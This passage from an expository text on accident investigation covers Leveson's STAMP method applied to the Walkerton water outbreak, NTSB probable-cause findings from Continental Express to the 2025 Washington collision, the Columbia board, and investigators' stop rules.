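7. Trace how the control structure changed in the years before the accident.
8. Recommend changes to the structure.

Most of the work is in the fifth step. It also differs most from a conventional investigation, because the analyst asks the same questions about a minister as about a machine operator.

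### Walkerton, from the well to the province

In May 2000 bacteria got into the drinking water of Walkerton, a town of 4,800 people in Ontario, Canada. Seven people died and more than 2,300 fell ill. Most of the harm came from a dangerous strain of E. coli. The provincial government appointed a judge, Dennis O'Connor, to lead a public inquiry, and Leveson used his findings in one of her fullest examples of STAMP analysis. The hazard was that the public would drink contaminated water. The two constraints were that the water had to stay clean and that somebody had to warn people in time if it did not.

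Well 5 at Walkerton drew all its water from five to eight metres below the surface, through fractured rock under thin soil. *Report of the Walkerton Inquiry* (O'Connor, 2002) found that 134 mm of rain fell in the five days to 12 May and that bacteria from manure on a nearby farm entered the well. The farmer had followed proper practice. Leveson classes this as another accident without a physical failure, because the well could not keep the bacteria out in such heavy rain.

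Stan Koebel managed the town's Public Utilities Commission, which operated the wells, and his brother Frank was the foreman. Their staff were supposed to measure the chlorine residual every day. This is the chlorine left after the rest has reacted with whatever is in the water, and if there is none, contamination may be overwhelming the treatment. For more than twenty years the staff had skipped the test on most days and recorded invented figures. Frank Koebel skipped the test on both 13 and 14 May, when it would almost certainly have shown no chlorine left.

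On 17 May a private laboratory told Stan Koebel that it had found E. coli in the town's water. Two days later the local health unit asked him about the water, and he said it was "okay". He was trying to hide that he had run another well without a chlorinator for several days, though that well turned out not to have caused the outbreak.

Leveson then examines the brothers' beliefs. They thought untreated water was safe and often drank it at the wells, and Stan Koebel did not know that E. coli could kill. Residents had complained about the taste of chlorine. When the province introduced compulsory certificates for operators in 1993, the brothers received theirs based on their experience, without meeting the new standard.

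Officials at the local health unit were slow to suspect the water because E. coli more often spreads through meat, some of the patients lived outside the town, and Koebel kept reassuring them. On 21 May they issued a boil-water warning on local radio, but only about half the residents learned of it that day.

The town's elected commissioners supervised the utility but knew little about water and concentrated on finances. In 1998 a provincial inspector reported serious problems. The commissioners asked Stan Koebel for an explanation and accepted his promise to fix the problems.

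The Ministry of the Environment approved Well 5 in 1979 without special conditions, although people already recognized that surface water could contaminate it. In 1994 the province's guidelines began to require continuous monitoring of wells like this one, but nobody checked the existing wells against them. Inspectors visited in 1991, 1995 and 1998 but had no instructions to review the daily records, where they could have spotted the false figures. Between January and April 2000 a laboratory told the ministry five times that it had found bacteria that suggested surface water was getting in. Ministry staff phoned the utility, which said it was dealing with the problem, and did not tell the local medical officer.

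According to Leveson, the provincial government cut the ministry's budget by 42% and laid off 900 of its 2,400 staff responsible for environmental monitoring and enforcement. In 1996 it also closed the government laboratories that tested drinking water. Those laboratories had reported bad results to the authorities, but the government did not require private laboratories to do the same. The Ministry of Health asked for a law requiring this in 1997, and the environment minister declined. The laboratory that found the E. coli on 17 May regarded its results as confidential to its client, Stan Koebel.

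The sixth step examines coordination and can reveal problems that are easy to miss when looking at one level at a time. Several people received the damning 1998 inspection report, but the local health inspector filed it away because he assumed the ministry would act, and the mayor assumed the utility would. Leveson mentions the same problem at a steelworks, where a signal between the blast furnace and the transport department stayed broken because each department was waiting for the other to repair it.

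The seventh step shows how a tolerable arrangement became a bad one. The town had handed supervision to commissioners who understood the water system, and did not notice when their successors no longer did. Livestock farming expanded and produced more manure than the old safeguards could handle. Sources of feedback disappeared one after another, including the government laboratories and a provincial programme for monitoring drinking water. Leveson compares a diagram of the structure as it should have worked with one of the structure in May 2000, and the most obvious difference is the number of feedback channels missing from the second.

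Her analysis yields dozens of flaws but gives little idea of how much each one mattered. O'Connor is more helpful here, because he says what he thinks would have happened if particular people had acted differently:

| Change | Who could have made it | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous monitors at Well 5 | Ministry of the Environment | No outbreak |
| Daily chlorine tests at Well 5 | Operators | A much smaller outbreak |
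| Telling the health unit the truth on 19 May | Stan Koebel | A warning that day and 300 to 400 fewer illnesses |
| A rule that laboratories must notify the authorities | Provincial government | A warning by 19 May at the latest and hundreds fewer illnesses |
| No budget cuts | Provincial government | A better chance that the ministry would have noticed the problems |

The first four rows are but-for claims of varying strength. The last is only a claim about likelihood, as claims about budgets typically are. This ranking would be hard to get from the control structure alone, because a missing monitor and a missing advisory committee look much the same on the diagram.

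### Looking for hazards in advance

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) applies the same ideas before anything has gone wrong. The analyst lists the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, draws the control structure, checks how each command could be unsafe in the four ways above, and works out what could cause each unsafe command. An STPA analyst asks what accidents a design, or even a sketch of one, would allow, whereas a CAST analyst asks why the controls did not prevent a particular accident.

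Leveson also applied STPA to Ontario's water system, this time designing the controls from scratch. One question was where laboratories should send their results. If they report only to the local utility, which then informs the ministry, a dishonest or confused manager can block the news. Reporting to both prevents this at little expense, and O'Connor thought that direct reporting would have spared hundreds of people from illness.

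Leveson chose the case partly because a thorough accident report already existed, so she knew where the real system had failed. That makes her analysis weaker evidence of foresight than it looks, but the reasoning does not depend on this knowledge. Anyone who drew the two possible routes for reporting a bad test result could have seen that one of them depended entirely on the person with the most reason to hide it.

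### Managers as controllers

STAMP has no separate category for management failure. A manager is a controller like any other, with goals, powers, sources of information and a process model. Leveson gives her current view in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, which appeared online in April 2026. She applies three familiar management ideas to controllers: each should have a responsibility, enough authority to carry it out, and some accountability, which depends at least partly on feedback.

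Her main example there is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Workers were restarting a reactor after replacing its catalyst, and they warmed it with a liquid called ethylbenzene. The ethylbenzene reacted with the catalyst and produced gas, although everyone had believed that the two could not react. A protective device then trapped the gas in the reactor by closing an outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, where the plant burns off waste gas. The pressure rose too fast for the relief valves, and the reactor exploded.

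The operators had increased the heat when it was already too high and had not responded to alarms. They thought the reactor was warming up too slowly, they expected alarms and fluctuations during a restart, and nothing in the control room showed how fast the temperature was rising. They had written their own restart instructions without enough experience to do so, and no safety expert had reviewed the instructions. Managers relied on the operators to stop the process if they saw something strange, but had not given them the training or information to recognize it.

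The belief about the catalyst had once been correct. Tests had shown that it did not react with ethylbenzene, but its composition later changed and nobody repeated the tests. Similar incidents had occurred at other Shell plants. Leveson wants to know whether the company ever recorded these incidents in its safety records, whether the designers at Moerdijk looked for them, and whether they saw them and thought they did not apply. The official accident report does not include this information. This is a practical problem for CAST. An analyst who works from somebody else's report can usually reconstruct what the operators believed, because investigators interviewed them, but may have only questions about the managers.

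Explaining managers' decisions by what they knew works well for the Walkerton commissioners, who had no idea how the utility treated its water, but less well for the provincial government. Leveson lists warnings from ministry staff, the provincial auditor, the environmental commissioner and others, none of which had much effect. When senior officials wrote in 1997 that the cuts could expose the ministry to lawsuits for negligence, the government responded by passing a law that protected it from such lawsuits.

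So the feedback had arrived, and somebody had understood it well enough to act, but the government did not care enough about safety to use it. STAMP can account for this because it includes a controller's goals and circumstances in the analysis, and Leveson lists an "antiregulatory culture" under the province. That phrase names the government's priorities without explaining them. Perrow complained that Vaughan had written about culture when she should have written about power, and the same complaint applies here.

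### Blame

Leveson says that STAMP will probably be of little use in lawsuits, because it does not assign blame to a particular person or group. She avoids blame because she thinks investigators looking for a culprit tend to stop once they find one. In Walkerton, government representatives argued that the Koebels alone were responsible, and anyone who accepted that would have had no reason to ask about laboratories, inspections or budgets.

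The health unit is a good test of her claim. Leveson lists the delay in warning the public as an inadequate control action. O'Connor found that the unit had acted diligently and that nobody should fault it for not issuing the warning sooner. These judgements are compatible because a warning can come too late to protect people even when officials have done everything one could reasonably expect. CAST lets the analyst record that the warning was late without implying anything about whether the officials acted reasonably.

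The separation is less comfortable in the Koebels' case. Leveson writes that the operators did not intentionally put the public at risk, which seems right, since they drank the water themselves. But O'Connor found that they knew their practices were unacceptable and against the ministry's guidelines. A person can sincerely believe that the water is safe and still know that he is falsifying records. An analysis that dwells on the operators' belief that the water was safe can make their behaviour look more innocent than it was.

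The method also does not stop anyone from blaming people higher up. Leveson's pages on the provincial government, which describe a long run of ignored warnings, read like an accusation. O'Connor's inquiry shows that an investigator can blame operators and still look beyond them. He wrote that there was "no excuse" for Stan Koebel's concealment, but he also traced the outbreak to inspection programmes and budget decisions.

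### Who draws the control structure

Leveson also promises that STAMP avoids arbitrary root causes. In a chain of events, the analyst can always add an earlier one, so where the chain begins is a matter of convenience. The analyst also chooses how to link the events. In 1995 an American Airlines jet was approaching Cali, in Colombia, when the pilot typed "R" into the navigation computer to select a radio beacon called Rozo. The computer selected a different beacon, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains and crashed. Leveson lists seven ways of explaining the pilot's entry, including haste in the cockpit, a chart whose label did not match the computer's, poor training by the airline, and the lack of an international standard for navigation databases. An analyst who had to name a single root cause could defend any of them. A STAMP analysis includes all seven, each at its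 own level.

This is a real improvement, but the analyst still has to make a choice, which is now who belongs in the control structure. Leveson's diagram for Walkerton lists a duty for the Canadian federal government, to make sure that a national public health system works, but the highest controller with its own box is the province. She also ends her analysis at the province, without examining whether the federal government did its part or discussing the voters who elected a government hostile to regulation. There may be good practical reasons for stopping there, but they are not given in the diagram.

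O'Connor faced the same kind of choice and sometimes chose differently. In describing the province's role, Leveson mentions that it ended funding for municipal water utilities. *Other Government Policies, Practices, and Procedures*, a chapter of the full Walkerton Inquiry report, lists provincial grants to municipalities and the financing of waterworks among the policies that "were not causes of the outbreak".

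The duties that the analyst writes in each box matter even more than the boxes, because a control counts as missing only if the analyst thinks it should have been there. Leveson makes the Ministry of the Environment responsible for continually reassessing the risk from existing wells, and counts its failure to do so as a flaw. Few people would object after seven deaths, but before May 2000 an official could have replied that no law required it and that the money would do more good elsewhere. An analyst who concludes that the ministry should have done it anyway is judging policy in hindsight.

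The method also makes some findings nearly certain in advance. Leveson expects to find contributions at every level of the structure, and *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare course slides, states that flawed management decisions are "almost always" present. Students who have learned this will look for such decisions until they find some. Finding them is useful for prevention, but it is not evidence that management causes most accidents. The holes that investigators find using Reason's model are not evidence of this either, for the same reason.

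Wahlström and Rollenhagen (2014) more modestly call control a "metaphor". They think that anyone who wants to use it must first settle, at least roughly, what kinds of component the system has, and they propose people, technology, organization and information. The word "metaphor" suits Walkerton because the people involved had motives and powers that a boiler and thermostat lack. The utility's staff sent the ministry false reports, and the government that depended on the ministry to keep water safe also cut its funds.

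Leveson concedes that in any accident model the selection of relevant factors is "in most cases, arbitrary and entirely the choice of the modeler". She made this objection to AcciMaps, and it applies to her control structures too, though they at least make the modeler's choice visible. A reader who thinks the federal government belongs in the analysis of Walkerton can see that she listed a duty for it but gave it no box in the control structure.

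## How official reports came to name management

Leveson could decide whom to include in a control structure. Official investigators make the same kind of choice, but they publish it as a finding that companies and governments have to respond to. For a long time these findings usually concerned the crew or the workers on duty, until the Zeebrugge and King's Cross inquiries, which Reason saw as a break with custom.

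### King's Cross and Dryden

On 18 November 1987 a fire that began under a wooden escalator at King's Cross underground station in London killed 31 people. Desmond Fennell, the barrister who led the public inquiry, reported a year later that a passenger had probably dropped a lighted match, which fell through the escalator and set fire to grease and rubbish underneath. Fennell also asked why the grease was there and why the staff were so badly prepared for a fire. He found that London Underground had come to see escalator fires as inevitable. The staff called them "smoulderings", and none had killed anyone before. James Reason lists undermanning, poor training, badly planned maintenance and defective equipment among the management problems behind the disaster.

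The Canadian judge Virgil Moshansky took a similar approach to the crash of an Air Ontario jet at Dryden, Ontario, on 10 March 1989. The captain took off with snow and ice on the wings, and 24 of the 69 people on board died. In his final report, published in 1992, Moshansky explained that the small onboard engine that starts the main engines was out of order, and Dryden had no ground equipment to start them. The captain had to keep a main engine running during the stop, and the airline did not allow de-icing with an engine running. Moshansky also examined the airline's management and the government department that supervised the airline. He held the captain responsible for the decision to take off, but concluded that the air transport system had failed him.

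### Probable cause and contributing factors

Fennell and Moshansky each led an inquiry into a single disaster and could organize their reports as they liked. Permanent agencies investigate most accidents, and they use fixed categories. In the United States, Congress requires the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) to establish the "cause or probable cause" of every civil aviation accident, as its chair explains in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026). The agency's staff draft a report, and its board members then meet in public to settle the report's findings, probable cause and recommendations (Homendy, 2026, *Opening Remarks on the Investigation into the Midair Collision*).

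The findings are numbered statements of what the investigators established or ruled out. The probable cause is a short statement of what the members believe brought the accident about. It can include several causes, and "probable" allows for some doubt. A contributing factor is something that helped cause the accident but that the members consider less important. A management decision can be an organizational cause, in the sense used here, under either heading, and the choice of heading shows how important the members think it was.

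The NTSB cannot fine a company or order it to change. It sends recommendations to whoever could act on them, and the recipients can decline. Once it has named an organization, it can recommend new training, a different way of supervising work or an outside review, or it can ask the regulator to inspect the organization more closely.

### Continental Express 2574

On the evening of 10 September 1991, mechanics in Houston began replacing the de-icing boots on the tail of an Embraer 120, a small propeller airliner. The boots are strips along the front edge of the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the top of the tail. To change one, mechanics have to remove the front edge, which is held on by about 47 screws above and 47 below. The NTSB's *Britt Airways, Inc., d/b/a Continental Express Flight 2574 In-Flight Structural Breakup* (1992) reconstructs the night, mainly from interviews:

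1. The evening supervisor in charge of the aircraft started the job early to help the night shift. The work cards were in the night shift's package, and he did not give them to his mechanics, so nobody recorded the work on them.
2. An inspector with time to spare offered to help. He climbed onto the tail and removed the top screws on the right side and then on the left. He was supposed to check the mechanics' work and was now doing it himself.
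3. The night supervisor asked whether anyone had started on the left side, but he asked a second evening supervisor, who was in charge of a different aircraft. That man looked up at the tail and said no. The tops of the stabilizers were 20 feet up and not visible from the ground. The night supervisor postponed the left boot to another night.
4. The inspector wrote in the log that he had helped to remove the boots. The night inspector had already read the log.
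5. One of the evening mechanics said that he told a night mechanic about the left screws. The night mechanic then got a different job. He said that he had passed the message on, but the colleague he named did not remember it.
6. The night shift moved the aircraft outside and finished the right side in the dark. An inspector working on top of the tail did not notice the empty holes on the left. About a dozen screws were left over, which did not worry the mechanic because he had used some new ones. The supervisor saw nothing written on the card for the left boot and released the aircraft.

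The first flight the next morning, to Laredo, was uneventful, although a passenger later said vibration had woken him. On the way back, the aircraft descended at 260 knots, faster than on the first flight but below its limit of 272. The air tore off the left front edge, the nose dropped and the aircraft broke up near Eagle Lake, Texas. All 14 people on board died.

Three of the four NTSB members who took part in the decision agreed that the probable cause was the failure of "maintenance and inspection personnel" to follow proper procedures. They listed two contributing factors: management had not ensured that staff followed the procedures, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates U.S. airlines, had not noticed.

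The fourth member, John Lauber, wrote that he was "perplexed" by the decision not to treat senior management as a cause. He wanted the probable cause to begin with management's failure to create "a corporate culture which encouraged and enforced adherence" to procedures, followed by the "consequent string of failures" by staff. He gave several reasons:

- Mechanics, inspectors and supervisors had all departed from procedure on the same night, which did not look like a few isolated mistakes.
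- Different employees had departed from procedure on two earlier jobs on the same aircraft. One had balanced a control surface on homemade blocks instead of the proper equipment, and others had not followed the required steps after an engine was overloaded.
- The airline's manual provided for a lead mechanic and a lead inspector, but managers had filled neither post. Lauber thought that the resulting confusion over who was in charge was directly causal, "more than any other single factor".
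- The airline's list of parts that needed a separate inspection after any work included the stabilizers, but its managers maintained that the front edge did not count. The night inspector therefore gave the finished job only a cursory look.

The majority accepted most of these facts. They even wrote that the problems went beyond the people in the hangar, and that management had not given its staff an adequate "safety orientation". The disagreement was mainly about how much weight to give management. The majority did not explain why they gave it less, but their findings suggest a defence. The manual was clear, the staff generally knew the correct procedures, and a single proper handover would probably have saved the aircraft. It is much less certain that stricter managers would have made this supervisor give one.

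Lauber replied that managers who let such lapses continue had made a string of failures "probable". As a claim about likelihood, this seems right. If the airline had dismissed everyone who made a mistake that night, the next shift would still have worked under the same managers. His point about the missing lead mechanic is more debatable. An FAA inspector said that supervisors in Houston did the lead mechanic's work, so leaving the post empty broke no rule. But there were two supervisors that evening, and the night shift asked the wrong one.

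Lauber's weakest claim is that such lapses were the "normal, accepted way of doing business" at the airline. Two earlier jobs are not enough to show this. Old handover forms might have shown how often staff skipped the procedure, but Lauber understood that the NTSB had cut short its review of maintenance records to make way for an FAA inspection team. That team found no problems with handovers. In November 1991, two months after the crash, the head of the FAA wrote to congratulate the airline on having "very few safety deficiencies".

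Lauber's dissent may have had more influence than the finding he opposed. According to CHISE's *Continental Express Flight 2574*, an online encyclopedia article, the researcher Meshkati wrote in 1997 that the crash was the most dramatic turning point for "safety culture" in the United States. But the NTSB sent all four of its recommendations to the FAA and none to the airline. Two of them called for closer supervision of maintenance, including unannounced inspections. Lauber proposed no others, so his wording would have changed the stated cause of the crash but not the recommendations.

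### The Columbia board

On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. About 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and damaged the heat shield on the left wing. The investigators placed "as much weight" on historical and organizational causes as on the physical one, according to the official report's executive summary, reproduced by Spaceflight Now. The investigation board's chairman, Hal Gehman, described the organizational cause as NASA's loss of "its system of checks and balances", as quoted by Warwick in FlightGlobal.

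The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) begins by complaining that many investigators find a technical fault, connect it to one person's mistake and stop there. Organizations then repair the part, retrain or replace the person, and wrongly believe they have solved the problem.

Much of the board's evidence concerned money and independence. The shuttle programme had lost 40% of its purchasing power over a decade, and NASA had cut its safety staff. The remaining safety offices got most of their money from the programme they were supposed to check, and one official held four overlapping safety roles. Government auditors had warned NASA in 1990 that its safety staff were not independent, and a review team repeated the warning in 1999.

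The board also documented pressure to keep to a schedule. NASA wanted to deliver a section of the International Space Station by February 2004, and Dulac and colleagues add that the agency gave shuttle employees screensavers that counted down to the launch. In October 2002 a large piece of foam hit one of the boosters. Managers gave this foam loss a lower classification than earlier losses from the same part of the tank, and postponed the deadline for a solution until after Columbia's flight.

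While Columbia was in orbit, engineers wanted pictures of the wing. Managers decided the pictures were unnecessary because they had already concluded that the foam strike was only a maintenance problem. The engineers' damage assessment took 40 minutes to present at one meeting, but the managers in charge of the mission heard a three-minute version. Pictures would have helped only if NASA could have repaired the wing or rescued the crew, but without pictures nobody had much reason to attempt a repair or rescue.

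The phrase "as much weight" expresses the board's judgement of how much attention each cause deserved, not a measurement. The foam strike clearly passes the but-for test, while a larger budget would only have made the accident less likely. The history of the shuttle supports the board's judgement. NASA redesigned the faulty booster joint after Challenger, then lost another shuttle after many of the same kinds of decision about a different part.

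The comparison with Challenger came largely from Diane Vaughan. According to NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), she wrote most of the report's eighth chapter, "History As Cause". The chapter applies her idea of the normalization of deviance to the foam. The shuttle's original design did not allow for foam strikes, but NASA expected to replace some heat-shield tiles after every flight and had budgeted for it. That made it easy to treat foam damage as more of the same. Like Vaughan's book, the chapter rejects Feynman's comparison with Russian roulette, because a person playing that game knows the danger.

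Vaughan wrote most of the chapter, so its agreement with her theory is not independent confirmation. The underlying records are better evidence because others can check them. They also show a difference between the two accidents. Engineers had expressed growing worry about the O-rings in a series of memos, but the board found no similar series about the foam.

The board used high-reliability research mainly as a standard for judging NASA. It looked for qualities such as open communication, a willingness to hear dissent and an ability to combine central control with local initiative. It then compared NASA with the US Navy's submarine programmes and with the Aerospace Corporation, which independently checks Air Force rockets before launch. The Navy had logged more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The board accepted the warning from Perrow's theory that extra layers of protection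 can create new problems, but it thought NASA could not safely assume that accidents were inevitable.

These comparisons are useful for generating ideas but are weak evidence about causes. The board chose organizations with good records and did not look for others with the same features that still had accidents. It also reported that 2.9% of the launches checked by the Aerospace Corporation failed, compared with 14.6% of commercial launches, but the rockets and customers may also have differed.

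The comparison with the Navy led the board to its most concrete organizational proposal, an independent engineering authority with the sole power to waive technical requirements. NASA headquarters would fund the authority, which would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. This proposal was easier to act on than the board's finding about culture, which NASA (2013) later called problematic, partly because it was not clear what "culture" meant.

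### The Alaska Airlines door plug

On 5 January 2024 a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. A door plug is a panel that fills an opening in the fuselage where some airlines have an emergency exit. Eight people had minor injuries, and the aircraft landed safely. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed four bolts from the plug to allow a repair, and nobody had put them back.

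Boeing required specialists to open and close these plugs, but according to the NTSB's *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout*, none were at work when somebody closed this one. Nobody had documented the job, so no quality inspector checked it. A missing record had also led to a missing inspection at Continental Express. Michigan Public (2025) reported that investigators still did not know who had closed the plug, and that even one of the four bolts could have prevented the blowout.

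This time the NTSB put the company first. *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282* gives the probable cause as the plug coming off because Boeing failed to provide "adequate training, guidance, and oversight", and lists the FAA's ineffective supervision as a contributing factor. This is close to the order Lauber wanted in 1992, although the probable cause statement does not mention culture.

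The case for naming the company was stronger at Boeing than in 1992, so the NTSB had not necessarily adopted Lauber's general view. In 1992 it had judged the airline's written procedures adequate. At Boeing it found repeated problems with the process for removing parts, and it recommended clearer guidance on when workers needed to make a record.

The recommendations were also more direct. The NTSB sent 11 new ones to the FAA and eight to Boeing. It asked Boeing to finish certifying a design change that would ensure the plugs were completely closed, to give factory staff more structured training, and to look for the causes of repeated lapses. It asked the FAA to set up an independent panel to review Boeing's safety culture.

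### The Washington collision

On 29 January 2025, a US Army helicopter and a regional airliner collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The NTSB settled its findings a year later. Its probable cause began with the FAA's decision to put a helicopter route very near a runway approach path, according to AIN's *NTSB Probable Cause Cites FAA Lapses in DCA Midair Collision* (2026). AVweb adds that several organizations had failed to identify and deal with known risks.

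The first cause named was thus a decision about airspace design. The board also addressed more immediate problems, and FLYING's *NTSB Cites Multiple Factors Behind Washington Midair Collision* (2026) mentions errors in the helicopters' altimeters and air traffic controllers' workload. But the NTSB's announcement, *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), emphasized failures of design, oversight and risk management by both the FAA and the Army.

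In the Continental Express and Alaska Airlines cases, the FAA's poor supervision of a company was a contributing factor. In this case, the FAA ran part of the system itself, since it lays out the routes and employs the controllers. The NTSB therefore treated the FAA much as it treated Boeing in the door plug finding. According to AIN, the NTSB issued 50 recommendations to the FAA, the Army and others, including reforms to how the FAA designs helicopter routes.

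### Boards, owners and legislators

Even these findings seldom go beyond the organization's own management and its regulator. Continental Express had grown from about 45 aircraft to 101, largely through mergers, and had entered bankruptcy protection. For about a year, one FAA inspector had covered its Houston headquarters alone. The NTSB recorded all this but made no finding about the airline's parent company or about whoever had set the number of FAA inspectors. Lauber also objected that the report left out relevant history about two senior managers. Both had held maintenance posts at other airlines while those airlines had serious maintenance problems, though he admitted he could not tell how much this mattered.

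In the door plug case, the NTSB's statement of probable cause names Boeing as a whole and does not distinguish its directors or shareholders from its factory managers. FlightGlobal's *Final NTSB report on Alaska 737 Max 9 blow-out* notes that the accident led to sweeping changes among Boeing's top executives, but the NTSB had not recommended any such changes.

The Columbia board went further than the NTSB usually does by writing that the White House and Congress had to recognize the role of their decisions in the accident and "take responsibility for safety in the future". However, the three recommendations in its chapter on organizational causes all concern NASA's structure. NASA could reorganize its safety offices itself, but it needed Congress to increase its budget.

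## Where the search for causes stops

The Columbia board traced the loss of the shuttle as far as decisions in the White House and Congress, but those decisions had causes too. Politicians who cut a space budget have other things to pay for, and they answer to voters. *Prerequisites for learning from accident investigations* (Cedergren and Petersen, 2011) points out that any answer about why an accident happened can be followed by another "why". Every organizational cause has its own causes in budgets, markets, laws and history, so every investigation has to stop somewhere. The facts may show that a budget cut contributed to an accident, but whether investigators should go on to ask why the cut was made depends on what the investigation is for.

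### An accident at a swimming pool

An invented accident makes the problem easier to see. A tanker delivers acid to a town swimming pool. The attendant connects its hose to the wrong inlet, and the acid runs into a tank of hypochlorite, which the pool uses as a disinfectant. The mixture gives off chlorine gas and twelve swimmers go to hospital. Someone who keeps asking why might produce this list:

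1. The attendant connected the hose to the wrong inlet.
2. The two inlets were side by side, with identical couplings and faded labels.
3. Nobody checked the connection, because the manager had let the second attendant go.
4. The town council had cut the pool's budget by a fifth.
5. The national government had reduced its grant to the council.
6. A recession had reduced the government's tax revenue.

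All six statements can be true. Couplings of different shapes would have prevented the mistake, and a second attendant would probably have caught it, so the first three items are necessary causes or close to it. The last three are less certain, since the council could have saved money on something else. A real case would also be less tidy than this list. The identical couplings could just as easily be traced to the firm that installed the tanks, or to a standards committee that never asked for different ones.

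### Where different rules would stop

A stop rule is an explicit or tacit rule for when an investigator stops looking for earlier causes. Cedergren and Petersen summarize three that Jens Rasmussen said investigators follow in practice. Investigators stop when they run out of information, when they reach a familiar kind of abnormal event that seems a reasonable explanation, or when they find a cure.

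At the pool, an investigator who stops at the first familiar explanation may never get past the attendant, because everybody knows that people mix up hoses. *The Need to Understand Why Things Go Wrong*, a book chapter, explains this habit with an idea from Nietzsche, who thought that people find the unknown uncomfortable and feel relief when they can reduce it to something they know. Familiarity explains why investigators stop but doesn't justify stopping, and different people find different things familiar. A chemical engineer who has seen identical couplings cause trouble might stop at the second item, and an accountant might go straight to the budget. Hollnagel and Speziali (2008), in *Study on Developments in Accident Investigation Methods*, call finding causes "a psychological rather than a logical process", which is a fair description of this rule.

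Hopkins offers a better reason for stopping, since he keeps only the necessary causes that somebody could have controlled. The control requirement excludes the recession but little else, because the attendant controlled the hose, the manager controlled the staffing, councillors controlled the pool's budget and ministers controlled the grant. An investigator looking for the last cause that anyone could control would therefore trace the accident back to the finance ministry. The requirement that a cause be necessary limits the search more, because nobody can be confident that a larger grant would have saved the second attendant's job. The stopping point also depends on whose control the investigator has in mind. The manager cannot change the grant, so a report for the manager could reasonably stop earlier than one for ministers.

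Many investigators examine only what falls within their remit. A workplace inspector with authority over employers could examine the council but not the government's grant. Flight Safety Foundation (2008) describes a review of Australian air accident reports with similar omissions. After a Piper Cheyenne crashed in New South Wales in 2004, the Australian Transport Safety Bureau did not discuss whether to reclassify the airspace, which people in the industry saw as a missed opportunity. Its report on a 2003 Cessna accident did not mention the regulator's oversight. The bureau may have thought these matters irrelevant, so the omissions do not prove that it felt unable to discuss them.

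A remit is set in advance, so it is harder to accuse the investigators of choosing their culprits. But the people who write it can leave themselves out. If the council appoints its own investigator and asks only about "operations at the pool", nobody will examine the council's budget.

The standard of proof can also end a search. The same Australian review mentions a coroner who questioned why the bureau took "probably" to mean a probability of at least 66% when it analysed human behaviour as a contributing factor. Suppose that investigators are 80% sure that a second attendant would have prevented the chlorine leak. They are also 80% sure that a larger grant would have kept that attendant in the job. The chance that the larger grant would have prevented the leak in this way is

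0.8 × 0.8 = 64%.

The missing attendant meets the bureau's standard but the grant does not, even though each step is quite likely. Investigators who apply one standard to every possible cause will therefore tend to leave out distant causes without deciding to. The coroner thought issues of high and low relevance should not need the same level of proof.

Investigators can also stop when no further recommendation would follow. How far they go depends largely on whether they stop at the first useful recommendation or the last. Those who stop at the first will recommend different couplings, while those who keep looking will go on to the staffing, the council's budget and perhaps the grant, until they reach a cause that nobody could be expected to act on.

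This is probably the most defensible rule for an agency whose main product is recommendations. However, it requires investigators to guess what is feasible, usually based on current budgets and laws. They may then leave a cause out of the report because it would be expensive to remove. If twenty pools have accidents after staff cuts, all twenty reports could recommend new couplings, locks and alarms without mentioning the cuts. Investigators could avoid this by also recording causes for which they have no recommendation.

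### What you look for is what you find

Investigators seldom choose a stop rule from scratch, because many of them work from a manual. In 2009 Jonas Lundberg, Carl Rollenhagen and Erik Hollnagel published a study of eight such manuals. They examined each manual's assumptions about how accidents happen and the kinds of factor it covered. All eight used what Hollnagel calls complex linear models, a class in which he includes Reason's Swiss cheese model. The manuals generally covered people, technology, organization and information.

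The three researchers concluded that the causes found in an investigation reflect the assumptions of the accident model, which they called "What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find". They added that these causes typically become a list of specific problems to fix. At the pool, an investigator whose manual covers equipment and staff will identify the couplings and the attendant as causes, and the council will replace the couplings and retrain the attendant.

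This is plausible, but a study of manuals can show only what investigators learn to look for. To see what they find, one has to read their reports. Cedergren and Petersen did this for all 35 railway accident reports that the national investigation boards of three Scandinavian countries issued in 2008 and 2009, leaving out trams, subways and thematic reports. They went through the analysis section of each report, picked out every sentence that described a cause, and sorted the causes by level:

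| Level of the cause | Board A | Board B | Board C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment and staff | 72% | 68% | 78% |
| Company and management | 24% | 27% | 19% |
| Regulators, associations and government | 4% | 5% | 3% |

Board C's figure in the bottom row represents about four sentences in eight reports. Boards A and B consistently used a formal method of investigation and Board C used none, yet the proportions are much the same. The median report named 78 causes at Board A, 33 at Board B and 6 at Board C, so the formal methods may have made the reports more detailed, but they do not seem to have led investigators to look any higher up.

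Cedergren and Petersen think that the investigators' experience mattered more. Most had technical or operational backgrounds, such as train driving or maintenance, and seemed to concentrate on what they knew. This fits Rasmussen's point about familiar explanations. However, all three boards recruited similar people, so the study could not show whether former managers or regulators would have written different reports. Counting sentences is also a crude way to measure emphasis, since an investigator may need ten sentences to explain a faulty brake and only one to report that no regulation covered it.

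In a follow-up study in 2010, Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel interviewed 22 accident investigators from different fields in Sweden. Many investigations stopped at what the researchers called "preventable causes", those for which a practical remedy was available at the time. Earlier research had identified biased thinking and politics as reasons why investigations fall short. The interviews revealed a wider range of reasons, most of which were more like the organizational causes of accidents than like flawed thinking. Cedergren and Petersen's interviews provide possible examples. All three railway boards complained of too few resources. None had more than four dedicated railway investigators, and the boards sometimes struggled to finish a report within the intended twelve months.

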